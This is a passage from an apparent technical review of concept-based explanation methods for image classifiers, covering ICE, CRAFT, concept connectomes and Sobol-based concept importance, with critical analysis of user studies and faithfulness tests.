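The example favours NMF because it includes a crop of pure wheel and a crop of pure grass. Still, it matches Zhang and colleagues' explanation of their results, which uses "mouth" and "eyes" as imagined concepts. They argue that only positive amounts make sense after a ReLU. PCA moves the origin and lets components point towards negative values, which makes the components less meaningful. Cluster centres point in meaningful directions, but several may point in nearly the same one, and a few isolated activations can produce a meaningless cluster. Zhang and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it separately.

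### Asking people to match concepts

The study tested whether people can recognise the concepts, using 157 participants recruited on Amazon's crowd-working site Mechanical Turk. It covered ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Inception-V3 on ImageNet, and ResNet-50 on the bird dataset. Each of these settings had three methods, which made nine groups of about 17 people on average.

Each question showed participants an image with one region highlighted. Five concepts from the same class appeared beside it, each illustrated by five example images, and participants had to choose the one that matched the region. The researchers had fitted ten concepts per class and used only the five with the highest weights. They took each test image from the 10% of images in which the concept was strongest, so that the concept, such as a dog's tail, would be visible. Participants practised on five images before seeing the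 15 test images. They also described each concept in one or two words and rated the explanations at the end.

The table gives the percentage of correct matches. Guessing would give 20.

| Setting | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001 each time). Its lead over clustering was significant only with Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). With ResNet-50 the lead could have been chance, and on the birds there was practically no difference. Clustering beat PCA in both ResNet-50 settings but not with Inception-V3 (p = 0.754). The researchers conclude only that NMF concepts are easier to interpret than PCA's and at least as easy as those from clustering.

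Two features of the design may have biased the gap between NMF and PCA, in opposite directions. The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20 per cent. Someone who guesses on all 15 questions has about a 40 per cent chance of scoring that low, so the rule probably removed more people from the groups that struggled and raised their averages, which would make PCA look better than it was. The display, however, favoured NMF because it used only images with high scores as examples, whereas a PCA component has two ends. In the crop example, people would see wheels for the component (1, 0, −1) and would never learn that its negative end stands for grass. PCA might have done better if the display had shown both ends.

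The methods differed much less on the other measures. Zhang and colleagues checked whether different people described a concept in similar words by comparing the words' vectors in GloVe, a standard word-vector table. The methods did not differ significantly on ImageNet, but on the birds, people described PCA's concepts less consistently than those from the other two methods. People also rated how understandable, sufficient and complete the explanations were, and these ratings did not differ significantly between methods in any setting.

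Participants' confidence was a particularly poor guide to their accuracy. In the first setting, those who saw PCA concepts reported 78 per cent confidence but were right 38 per cent of the time. Those who saw NMF concepts were equally confident and right twice as often. Asking participants only how well they understood the concepts would therefore have shown no difference between the methods.

The methods thus rank differently on fidelity and intelligibility. PCA is best at preserving the network's predictions, but people find its concepts hardest to match. They match the concepts from clustering reasonably well, although clustering has the lowest fidelity. NMF ranks second on fidelity and first or joint first on intelligibility. This makes it the best compromise of the three, though Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they claim in their abstract that it is superior on both. The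 matching task also doesn't test whether the network uses the concepts, since participants could have done equally well with concepts that it ignores.

### Simple classifiers on top of the concepts

ICE feeds rebuilt activations into the network's own final layer. Zhang and colleagues noted that one could discard the original activations and use the rebuilt ones for all predictions. The explanation would then be exact, because it would describe the model that people actually use. With 30 or more concepts from NMF or PCA, accuracy would fall by 2 to 5 per cent.

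Once the concepts are the input, the analyst can replace the old final layer with another classifier. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree for CNN Models*, used a decision tree. Their method, TreeICE, averages each concept's coefficients over the grid and learns a series of yes-or-no questions about the averages. For example, a test image might be similar to the concept "yellow body" but not to the next concept, and so on until the tree reaches the label "Canada warbler". The tree can be trained on the network's predictions to explain the network, or on the true labels to replace it.

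They tested it on groups of 4 to 14 bird classes. Averaged over all settings, the tree agreed with the network on 78.7 per cent of images and ICE's linear version on 88.9 per cent. The order reversed with only five concepts and many classes, where the linear version fell to 20 per cent or lower while the tree stayed above 50.

Mutahar and Miller then asked 70 people to predict which of four species the network would choose for an image, which tests their understanding of the network more directly than matching concepts does. Participants who saw the tree were right 74.7 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for those who saw the linear explanation. The reported p-value of 0.02 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would roughly double it, leaving it just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The tree group was also more confident and gave its explanation higher ratings for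 satisfaction and sufficient detail, but the two groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how well they felt they understood the system. Layout may explain some of the tree's advantage, since the tree fits into one diagram, whereas users of the linear version had to go through the classes one by one.

People were therefore better at predicting the network's output with the explanation that matched it less often. ICE's linear explanation uses the network's own weights, so its contributions are parts of the real class score. The tree introduces new questions and thresholds, and even if it matched the network's output on every image, this would not show that the network computes its output in that order or applies any thresholds.

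For doctors who examine skin lesions, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, replaced the final layer with a calculation called weight of evidence. For a chosen diagnosis, it compares how likely a concept's score would be if the diagnosis were true and if it were false, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. Each concept then counts for or against the diagnosis by a definite amount, and the doctor makes the decision. With eight NMF concepts and seven possible diagnoses, the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were as follows:

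| Network | Original | ICE | ICE with weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.1 | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 75.7 |

The test set had only 140 images, and the scores varied by 6 to 8 points between repeated runs, so these differences mean little. The difference was larger with five concepts on ResNeXt-50, where weight of evidence scored 73.2 and plain ICE scored 63.7. With seven or more concepts, both matched the original network. Le and colleagues found that PCA again performed best, but they used NMF because they expected it to be easier to interpret. They had not yet tested the tool with doctors, who would see the concepts as example images labelled "Feature 1" to "Feature 8".

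Kůr and colleagues tried to improve classification from the coefficients on all of ImageNet, refitting the final layer and also adding a small neural network to correct its output. Neither reduced the error in the class scores by more than about 6 per cent for NMF. Most of the lost information seems to disappear when the activations are converted to coefficients, so a better classifier cannot recover it. This is compatible with the gain Le and colleagues saw with five concepts, because a small change in the scores may be enough to correct a label.

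One remedy is to use far more concepts and have each decision depend on only a few. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) built a dictionary of 3,000 NMF concepts for ImageNet. They measure the angle between the activation and each concept, subtract a learned threshold and set negative results to zero, rather than solving for coefficients. A linear classifier using the remaining concepts, 21 per image on average, reached 79.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.9 for the original ResNet-50. The small number of concepts per image is more impressive than the accuracy, because the dictionary has more concepts than the 2,048 channels of the network's last layer and so need not lose any information.

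Schrodi and colleagues call their concepts faithful because erasing the blade from a picture of a chainsaw lowers the picture's similarity to the "saw blade" concept. This test confirms that the concept responds to the blade, but it does not measure the class score, so it does not show whether the original network relied on the blade to recognise a chainsaw.

Hossain and colleagues also gave up linearity. In their model each concept is a node in a graph, and a small attention network learns how strongly the nodes should influence one another and makes the prediction. On PH2, a collection of 200 skin images, it reached an AUC of 0.96 (1 would mean that it ranks every melanoma above every harmless mole) while using two of its ten concepts. But each node holds more than a coefficient: it holds an average of the full activations of the image's patches, weighted by how strongly the concept is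 present in each. Parts of the activations that the concepts don't capture therefore still reach the classifier, so its accuracy can't be credited to the concepts alone.

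## 2022: crops, recursion across layers and tests with people

In 2022, Fel and colleagues proposed CRAFT, which keeps ICE's factorisation but changes what goes into the table and can factorise more than once. ACE and ICE both require the analyst to choose one layer in advance, and any concepts blended together in that layer stay blended. Fel and colleagues wanted to fix this. CRAFT also ranks concepts by importance, using Sobol indices, and produces a heat map for each concept to show where it appears in an image. Fel and colleagues also compared concepts with heat maps in tests with people, which to their knowledge nobody had done systematically.

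### Choosing images and cutting them up

To explain a class, CRAFT starts from the images that the network assigns to it, whatever their true label, because using only correctly classified images might hide the biases behind the network's errors. Fel and colleagues show a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classified as "shovel". According to CRAFT, the two most influential concepts were dirt and one that Fel and colleagues label "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow. The network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers in training.

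CRAFT then takes random crops of these images, enlarges each one to the network's input size, and records the activation it produces. Many modern networks train on crops, so crops should be closer to their training data than ACE's grey-padded segments. Enlarging a crop still hides the object's size in the original photograph, a fault that Posada-Moreno and colleagues found in ACE.

In a convolutional network, CRAFT averages the activation over the grid, so each crop becomes one row of A. NMF factorises A into U and W, with 25 concepts in all experiments. For the class "chain saw", the most important concepts appear to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. For a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed, as ICE does.

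Unlike a grid position, a crop cuts a region off from its surroundings, which is an advantage. The activation at one position in a late layer's grid can depend on a very wide area of the image. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) puts this area at 435 pixels across for the last block of ResNet-50, wider than a standard 224-pixel input. The activation at a grassy position may therefore partly reflect a dog standing next to it, which a crop of pure grass would exclude.

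However, pooling mixes whatever is inside the crop. Take a crop with two positions, one showing only wheel, (2, 1, 0), and one showing only grass, (0, 1, 2). ICE would get two pure rows from it, but CRAFT gets their average, (1, 1, 1), which is an equal mix of the two. NMF can separate the concepts only if other crops contain them in different proportions. Crop size therefore matters, and the analyst has to set it. *Cluster Paths* (2025) ran a small search over crop size and number of concepts before comparing its own method with CRAFT on photographs of faces.

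### Grass at the top and grass at the bottom

Fel and colleagues object that ICE works "at the level of convolutional kernels" and therefore finds only localised concepts. For example, they say it would treat grass at the bottom of an image as a different concept from grass at the top. Bhusal and colleagues also say that ICE finds only localised concepts.

This objection does not fit how ICE builds its table. Every position of every image is a row of the same table, all rows share one dictionary, and no column records where a row came from. The network also applies the same filters at every position. If the grass at the top and the grass at the bottom both have the activation (0, 1, 2), ICE gives each one unit of grass. The objection would be fair against a method that joined all 49 positions of an image into one long row, because each position would then have its own columns.

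A weaker version of the objection is plausible, because two patches of grass can have different activations when their surroundings differ. For example, grass beside a wheel might have the activation (0.4, 1.2, 2), which ICE would decompose into one unit of grass and 0.2 of wheel. If grass at the bottom of photographs usually has different neighbours from grass at the top, a large enough dictionary might contain a separate concept for each. CRAFT is less prone to this while it learns the dictionary, because a crop of grass fills the whole input wherever it came from. Fel and colleagues report no experiment comparing the two methods on this, so how often ICE splits a concept by position is unknown.

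### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Recursion addresses the blending of concepts in late layers. A classifier has to separate its classes by the final layer, and Fel and colleagues argue that it does so by gradually merging the activations of images from the same class. This can also merge distinct concepts within the class. The crops for a late-layer concept may therefore have no obvious common theme, even though the network still represented their contents separately a few layers earlier.

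Fel and colleagues illustrate the remedy with the ImageNet class "parachute". Suppose that the first factorisation used 10,000 crops and that one of its concepts, C, makes no sense to the analyst. CRAFT then proceeds as follows:

1. It ranks the crops by their coefficient for C and keeps the top 10 per cent, here 1,000 crops.
2. It computes the activations of these crops at an earlier layer g′ and pools them into a new table A′.
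3. It factorises A′ ≈ U′W′ᵀ. The columns of W′ are the sub-concepts C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on.

The analyst can treat a sub-concept in the same way, which in this case would leave 100 crops. The first factorisation follows the same pattern, since the output layer groups images into a class and an earlier layer can separate them. Fel and colleagues therefore regard ACE and ICE as performing a single step of the recursion.

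An earlier layer can separate concepts that a later layer merges. In a very small network, for example, one early channel might respond to a parachute's cloth and another to its cords, and a later channel might add the two. A crop of cloth with the early activation (2, 0) and a crop of cords with (0, 2) would then both produce a 2 in the later channel. No factorisation of the later layer can separate these crops, but NMF at the earlier layer easily can. However, the rest of the network receives only the sum, so the class score cannot depend on which was present. In such a case, the sub-concepts are easier to name than C, but they restore a distinction that the network computed and then dropped.

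A sub-concept may also be something that appears alongside a concept instead of a part of it. In the earlier example of four crops, crop 4 contains the most wheel but also a unit of grass. CRAFT does not subtract the other concepts before it factorises again, so a second factorisation of wheel-rich crops could return grass as a "sub-concept" of wheel. Selecting a fixed 10 per cent of the crops adds to this risk. If only 2 per cent contain a concept, four fifths of the selected crops contain little or none of it.

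A person makes most of the decisions in CRAFT's recursion, although Fel and colleagues describe it as automatic and say that it finds the right level of detail. The recursion is meant for concepts that "remain difficult to understand", so the user judges which ones to split. The user also chooses the earlier layer, the number of parts and when to stop. CRAFT thus replaces one choice of layer with several. Each split also leaves fewer crops, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF needs enough examples of a class to build a useful dictionary. A user who keeps splitting until every group looks familiar will end up with concepts that people can name, whether or not they are separate in the network.

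### Spotting the intruder

Fel and colleagues recruited 73 unpaid volunteers to test whether sub-concepts are more coherent than the concepts they come from. Thirty-six worked in machine learning and had responded to an announcement at the researchers' own laboratories and companies. The other 37 had no expertise in machine learning.

In the first task, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to pick out the intruder, which belonged to a different concept from the others. Everyone completed 15 rounds with concepts and 15 with sub-concepts. In the second task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two groups it fitted better. Guessing would be correct 20 per cent of the time in the first task and 50 per cent in the second.

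| Result (per cent) | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder among concepts | 70.2 | 61.1 |
| Found the intruder among sub-concepts | 74.8 (p = 0.18) | 67.0 (p = 0.043) |
| Preferred the sub-concept | 76.1 (p < 0.001) | 75.0 (p < 0.001) |

The gain in the first task is small, at less than one extra correct answer per person in 15 rounds, and among the experts it may be due to chance. The main finding is that both levels are fairly coherent, since people found the intruder at least three times as often as they would have by guessing.

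The preference for sub-concepts is much clearer, but the task made it likely. A sub-concept comes from a smaller, more uniform set of crops that includes the crop in question. Any sensible way of dividing a mixed group, such as by colour, would probably do well on this test. Fel and colleagues did not compare their method with splitting the same crops again at the original layer, so the results cannot separate the benefit of going to an earlier layer from the benefit of making smaller groups.

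Another of their experiments shows that coherence alone proves little. They ran CRAFT on a ResNet-50 with random weights and found that its concepts were based mainly on colour. They count this as a successful check, because the trained network's concepts looked quite different and so must depend on what it had learned. But crops with similar colours are coherent too, and people might well spot an intruder among them, even though the random network had learned nothing.

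Both tasks compare groups of pictures, so they also do not show that the network builds C out of C₁, C₂ and C₃. Testing the hierarchy would require removing C₁ from the activations at the earlier layer, running the rest of the network, and measuring how much the coefficient of C falls at the later layer.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

A second study measured whether explanations help people predict what a network will do. It followed a benchmark that Colin, Fel and colleagues had introduced in 2021 to test heat maps. In each of three sessions, participants study five images with the network's prediction and an explanation, then predict its output for seven new images without any explanation. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

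The benchmark has three scenarios. In the first, people try to discover a bias in a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves. The second uses leaves, which untrained people find hard to classify, and the third uses two species of fox to study complicated errors. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with and without its local maps, which show where each concept occurs in an image.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
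|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six heat-map methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT without local maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT's advantage is large only for huskies and wolves. In that scenario, people who trained without explanations correctly predicted 62 per cent of the network's answers. Those who saw Grad-CAM, the best heat map here, predicted 82 per cent, and those who saw CRAFT predicted 94 per cent. Without the local maps, CRAFT reached 85 per cent, so concepts alone were about as useful as Grad-CAM. Most of CRAFT's lead over heat maps came from showing people both what the network responded to and where it was in the image.

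For leaves, CRAFT and the best heat map differ by about one percentage point of accuracy. With 32 participants making 21 predictions each, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The abstract's claim that CRAFT improves significantly on two of the three scenarios is therefore well supported for the first but weakly supported for leaves, at least in comparison with heat maps. CRAFT's lead over ACE is larger in both.

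On the foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing between two species, while those who saw no explanation were right 60 per cent of the time. Fel reports in his thesis that heat maps had helped users find biases in simple settings but failed in complex ones. One hypothesis was that heat maps show only which parts of an image a network uses, not what it detects there, and CRAFT was developed in response. But in the complex setting of the foxes, showing people what the network detected did not help either, so the lack of this information cannot be the whole reason heat maps failed.

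The groups were small, with 22 to 32 people for each type of explanation. For huskies and wolves, Fel and colleagues give a total of 84 participants, but the group sizes they list add up to 76. They list no groups for the heat maps, whose scores presumably come from people recruited at another time for the earlier benchmark. This makes small differences between concepts and heat maps harder to trust.

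Accurate predictions do not prove that the network uses the concepts. If wolves usually appear against a certain background, people can predict "wolf" from the background even if the network relies on something else that tends to appear with that background.

### Measuring the links between layers

Kowal and colleagues observe that CRAFT has no way to measure how much a sub-concept contributes to the concept above it. Their Visual Concept Connectome adds such a measure. For one class, it produces a graph whose nodes are the concepts in each layer, with weighted links from earlier concepts to later ones.

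The method first clusters the positions in an image's last grid into segments. It then clusters the positions in the grid below separately within each segment, and continues down to the earliest chosen layer. For each segment, it blanks out the rest of the image, enlarges the segment and passes it through the network up to the layer where it was found. It pools the resulting activations and clusters those from 50 images with k-means, using the cluster centres as concepts. The segments follow what each layer responds to better than ACE's do. In ResNet-50, their average size grows from 4 per cent of the image in an early layer to 48 per cent in a late one, while ACE's stay at about 2 per cent. But blanking out the surroundings again gives the network unnatural input, and k-means again allows each segment only one concept.

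To weigh a link, Kowal and colleagues train a CAV v for the earlier concept, as in TCAV. For each segment x of the later concept, let d(x) be the distance between the segment's activation at the later layer and the centre of that concept. The weight of the link is the share of segments for which

−∇d(x)·v > 0,

where the gradient is with respect to the earlier layer's activations. If this holds, adding a little of the earlier concept moves the segment closer to the later one. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would reverse its meaning, but describes it in words as here.) In VGG-16's graph for "tow truck", for example, "wheel on the road" has links from wheels and from asphalt.

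Like the TCAV score, this weight does not reflect the size of the effect. It therefore does not measure how much the earlier concept contributes to the later one, and the weights of all the links into a concept need not add up to 1.

Kowal and colleagues checked the nodes and the links separately. For 50 ImageNet classes, they subtracted one randomly chosen concept at each of four layers, and accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. To check the links, they averaged the weights along every path from a concept to the class. Concepts with stronger paths tended to produce higher class scores when the input contained only their segments. This is evidence that the weights as a whole are related to the output, but it does not confirm any single link between two intermediate concepts.

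When they analysed every layer of three networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20, roughly a third of the way through the network, and fell to about two at the end, usually the object and its background. The decline fits Fel and colleagues' premise that late layers merge concepts. Part of the decline may come from the method, which divides segments further at each step towards the earlier layers and so tends to find more concepts there. However, this would not explain why the peak comes after the first layers.

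The graph can also help trace a mistake. A ResNet-50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw. The tricycle's wheel and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, but from the second of the four chosen layers onwards, the background and the folding hood resembled rickshaw concepts. Kowal and colleagues say this resemblance may have caused the error. A graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute, and one of all layers takes 36 hours.

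### Single neurons, single images and transformers

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) object that CRAFT starts from the final layer and so finds only concepts that serve the classification, and that the connectome's concepts are hard to locate in the network's components. They start from neurons (here, single channels) that respond to an image more strongly than to 99 per cent of other images. They set each one to zero, find the neurons in the next layer whose activations drop most, and keep the links to those that also share many of its most activating images. Repeating this through the layers gives one circuit per starting neuron, without any factorisation. A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including some for the sky, flags and a clock.

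This procedure measures the effect of removing something, which the connectome's gradients only approximate. When Kwon and colleagues silenced all the neurons in an image's circuits in ResNet-50, the average score fell from 17.2 to 6.4. Silencing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 15.7. However, the circuits begin with neurons that are unusually active for the image, and silencing those would probably lower the score more than silencing random ones even if the links were wrong. Of 33 participants, 70 per cent thought that the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the connectome, but such ratings measure how convincing a circuit looks. Because the procedure relies on single neurons, it also loses the main advantage of factorisation, which can find a concept spread over many channels.

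Others follow concepts or images through the layers without removing anything. *ConceptFlow* (2025) traces concepts that already have names. In its example, "has vertical stroke" and "has curve" lead to "has cornered shape" and then to the digit 7, but "quadrupedal" also appears along the way. *Cluster Paths* groups images that take the same route through a network's layers. In a comparison on hair colour, one route contained warm-toned pictures of brown-haired people whom the network had wrongly labelled blond, and CRAFT gave high importance to warm, yellow and pink concepts. *Cluster Paths* concludes that the two methods complement each other, since CRAFT can also show which pixels are responsible.

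A link that holds for a class on average may not hold for a particular image, so Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, calculate the influence of one concept on another for each image. They also tested the links directly by adding and removing concepts in an earlier layer in order of their estimated influence on a later concept. This is close to the test that CRAFT's recursion lacked. Integrated gradients did best of the ways they compared to calculate influence. This method adds up the gradient along a path from a blank activation to the actual one, so it takes account of the size of the effect, unlike the share of positive gradients used in the connectome.

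Researchers who study language models had already trained substitutes for parts of a network in order to make the links between layers explicit. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, did this for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector. Each layer of a transformer contains a small network called an MLP, which processes these vectors one at a time. If yⱼ is the output of the MLP in layer j, the substitute computes

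yⱼ ≈ z₁W₁ⱼ + z₂W₂ⱼ + … + zⱼWⱼⱼ,

where zᵢ holds the coefficients of layer i, only a few of which differ from zero, and Wᵢⱼ is a dictionary that converts them into a contribution to layer j. The terms add up exactly to the substitute's output, so there is no need to estimate each layer's share from gradients. On average over the layers, the substitutes captured between 85 and 95 per cent of the variance in the original outputs, depending on the network, the dataset and the way of limiting the coefficients.

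The network matched its original accuracy using only the four most important of the 12 layers' contributions to the final representation, and removing the most important one reduced accuracy substantially. Each layer's output for image patches depended mainly on that layer's own coefficients, while its output for the extra vector that summarises the whole image drew on many earlier layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues thus measure how much whole layers contribute, which is coarser than measuring whether a wheel concept contributes to a truck concept.

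*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses related substitutes to follow individual concepts through CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Concepts in the early and middle layers had the most influence on later concepts and the output. The share of higher-level concepts, such as objects, abstract ideas and written text, rose gradually with depth. If other networks behave the same way, there is no obvious layer at which a user of CRAFT should split a concept.

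## 2022 to 2023: scoring how much each concept matters

A concept may be necessary for rebuilding the activations but make no difference to the predicted class. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. People can easily assume that a familiar concept shown next to the label affected the prediction, so a method also has to score each concept's importance.

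ACE and ICE based their scores on TCAV's derivative, the rate at which the class score rises as the activation moves towards a concept. Fel and colleagues object that the gradients of large vision networks are noisy, and they expect more noise the further the chosen layer is from the output. A derivative describes only a tiny step, and a slightly different activation may give a very different value. The problem disappears at the layer just before a linear output, but CRAFT's recursion also uses earlier layers.

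### Turning the concepts up and down

CRAFT instead varies the amount of each concept between zero and its actual value and measures how much the output changes. The calculation comes from sensitivity analysis, which studies how a model's inputs affect its output. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) had already used it to make heat maps by masking regions of an image rather than concepts.

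Take an image with coefficients u₁ to uᵣ. CRAFT draws a random number mᵢ between 0 and 1 for each concept, multiplies the coefficients by these numbers, and rebuilds the activation as

m₁u₁w₁ + … + mᵣuᵣwᵣ.

It passes this through h and records the class score Y. A mask value of 0 removes a concept, and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. After many draws, the total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[V(Y | all masks except mᵢ)] / V(Y),

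where V is the variance and E is the average. The numerator holds all the other concepts at some random level, measures how much the output varies when only concept i changes, and averages this over the possible levels of the others.

A concept's total index includes its interactions with other concepts. Y can be written as the sum of a constant, a term for each concept alone, a term for each pair, and so on, up to a term that involves all r concepts. Because the masks are independent, there is exactly one way to choose these terms so that they are uncorrelated, and their variances then add up to V(Y). The total index of a concept is the share of V(Y) that comes from all the terms in which it appears.

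To estimate the variance in the numerator, CRAFT compares pairs of masks that differ only in the entry for concept i and takes half the average squared difference between their outputs. It spreads its masks evenly over the possible values instead of drawing them purely at random. Fel credits this technique with halving the time needed to compute the earlier heat maps, compared with the best existing method. Even so, 32 starting masks and 25 concepts require more than 800 runs of h per image, whereas a gradient requires one forward and one backward pass.

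### Two worked cases

Suppose first that h is linear and that two concepts contribute 3 and 1 to a class score of 4, so Y = 3m₁ + m₂. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. The first concept therefore accounts for a variance of 9/12 and the second for 1/12, out of a total of 10/12. Their indices are 0.9 and 0.1, although their shares of the score are 0.75 and 0.25.

When the output is linear in the concepts, each concept's Sobol index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. Squaring increases the largest contribution's share. If one concept contributes 5 and ten others contribute 1 each, the first makes up a third of the score but has an index of 0.71. A bar chart of Sobol indices can therefore make the output seem to depend on fewer concepts than it does.

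If the output is instead the product of the two masks, Y = m₁m₂, each concept is useless without the other. The average of Y is 1/4 and the average of Y² is 1/9, so the variance is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. With m₂ fixed, varying m₁ gives a variance of m₂²/12, which averages 1/36, or 4/144. Each concept therefore has a total index of 4/7. The two indices sum to 8/7 because both include the interaction, which accounts for 1/7 of the variance. Total Sobol indices add up to 1 only if there are no interactions, so they are not percentages of the score.

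The index also drops the sign of a concept's contribution. In the example used for ICE, wheel contributed 2.5 to the class score and grass contributed −3.0. Their indices are 0.41 and 0.59, so grass ranks first although it lowers the class score. Contributions of 2.5 and 3.0 would produce the same indices. An analyst has to check the direction of the effect separately, for example by removing the concept and seeing whether the score falls.

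### Removing and adding concepts

Fel and colleagues tested their ranking on a ResNet50V2 trained on ImageNet by deleting or inserting concepts in order of importance. They used 100,000 randomly chosen images and repeated the test with five random seeds. Ranking concepts by Sobol indices made the class score fall faster under deletion and rise faster under insertion than ranking them by TCAV scores. The same held when they replaced NMF with PCA or two other factorisations.

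Because this experiment compares two rankings of the same concepts, it supports using Sobol indices over TCAV scores but offers no evidence that CRAFT finds better concepts than other methods. TCAV may also have been easy to beat, since with a linear h every TCAV score is 0 or 1, so many concepts tie and the scores give little basis for ranking them.

Bhusal and colleagues compared whole methods, each with its own concepts. With ResNet-34, CRAFT scored 0.93 for insertion and 0.75 for deletion on ImageNet, and 0.95 and 0.60 on CelebA, a collection of faces. They report that their own method, FACE, clearly beats both ICE and CRAFT on deletion. Its lead could come from better concepts or from a better ranking. They score deletion so that higher is better, the reverse of Fel and colleagues, so the numbers from the two papers can't be compared directly.

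### A heat map over concepts

Fel, Boutin and colleagues noticed that these importance scores are heat-map methods applied to coefficients instead of pixels. A heat-map method assigns a number to each part of a function's input. Here the function is h(uWᵀ), which turns coefficients into a class score, and each part is one concept's coefficient. TCAV's derivative corresponds to the plain gradient, one of the earliest heat-map methods. The group adapted seven other methods in the same way.

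At the penultimate layer, where the rest of the network is linear, most of these methods reduce to simple formulas. The contribution of concept i is cᵢ = uᵢ(θ·wᵢ), and b is the bias. In the earlier example, a crop with one unit of wheel and two of grass scores 11 for the class "lawn mower", with a bias of zero.

| Method | What it calculates | Result if h is linear | Wheel | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
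| Gradient | Slope at the actual activation | θ·wᵢ | 5 | 3 |
| Gradient × Input | Slope times coefficient | cᵢ | 5 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | Average slope on the way from zero, times coefficient | cᵢ | 5 | 6 |
| Occlusion | Fall in score when the concept is removed | cᵢ | 5 | 6 |
| RISE | Average score over random masks that leave the concept whole | b + ½(c₁ + … + cᵣ + cᵢ) | 8 | 8.5 |
| Sobol | Share of variance | cᵢ² / (c₁² + … + cᵣ²) | 0.41 | 0.59 |

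The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients has an extra factor of ½, which looks like a mistake and doesn't affect the order. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies, gives every concept a score of zero here because the gradient is constant.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE are optimal at this layer for three tests of faithfulness, including concept deletion and insertion. With a linear h, removing any set of concepts lowers the score by exactly the sum of their contributions. Removing concepts in order of contribution, largest first, therefore gives the largest possible fall at every step. The same order is best for insertion. Any method that ranks concepts by cᵢ is therefore optimal, including RISE, whose scores rise with cᵢ. The plain gradient fails in the example because it puts wheel first. Sobol indices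 give the right order if no contribution is negative, but otherwise they may not.

The third test, C-μFidelity, removes random sets of concepts, all of the same size, and calculates the correlation between each set's summed importance and the resulting fall in the output. If the importance scores are the contributions themselves, the two numbers are always equal and the correlation is 1. RISE halves the contributions and adds a constant. Because every set has the same size, the constant adds the same amount to every sum, and the correlation stays at 1. Sobol indices depend on the squared contributions, and squaring is not a linear change, so their correlation is generally below 1 even when they rank the concepts correctly.

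### What the theorems leave open

The theorems apply to the class score before the softmax and assume that "removing" a concept means setting its coefficient to zero. Under these conditions, all three tests measure how well a method recovers cᵢ, which takes one multiplication to calculate. Occlusion performs the same operation as the first step of the deletion test. Perfect results at this layer therefore follow from the algebra and provide no new information about the network.

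The tests also start from the activation rebuilt from the concepts, so they don't measure what the concepts miss. All four optimal methods would pass every test even on the activation in the ICE example whose residual accounted for two thirds of the class score.

At earlier layers the proofs fail, because a concept's effect can depend on which others are present. Suppose that a lawn mower's score is

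2·grass + max(5·blade + 5·handle − 5, 0),

and that an image has one unit of each concept. The score is 7, with 2 points from grass and 5 that require both blade and handle. Occlusion assigns 2 to grass and 5 each to blade and handle, which sums to 12. Integrated Gradients assigns 2, 2.5 and 2.5, which sums to 7.

There is also no longer a single best order, so a method could do well on a deletion test and badly on an insertion test without having made a mistake. In a deletion test, removing concepts in Occlusion's order (blade, handle, grass) takes the score from 7 to 2, 2 and then 0. Removing grass second would be better, because handle adds nothing once blade is gone, and the score would reach 0 one step sooner. But in an insertion test, handle should come second, because blade and handle together score 5, while blade and grass score only 2.

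Fel, Boutin and colleagues tested eight importance methods on four successive blocks of a ResNet-50. On all three tests of faithfulness, the methods tended to do better in blocks closer to the output. They recommend NMF at the penultimate layer with Integrated Gradients. However, CRAFT's recursion goes back to earlier layers because the late ones merge concepts. If both findings hold, importance scores are most reliable at the layers where concepts are most likely to be mixtures.

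### Different images, different reasons

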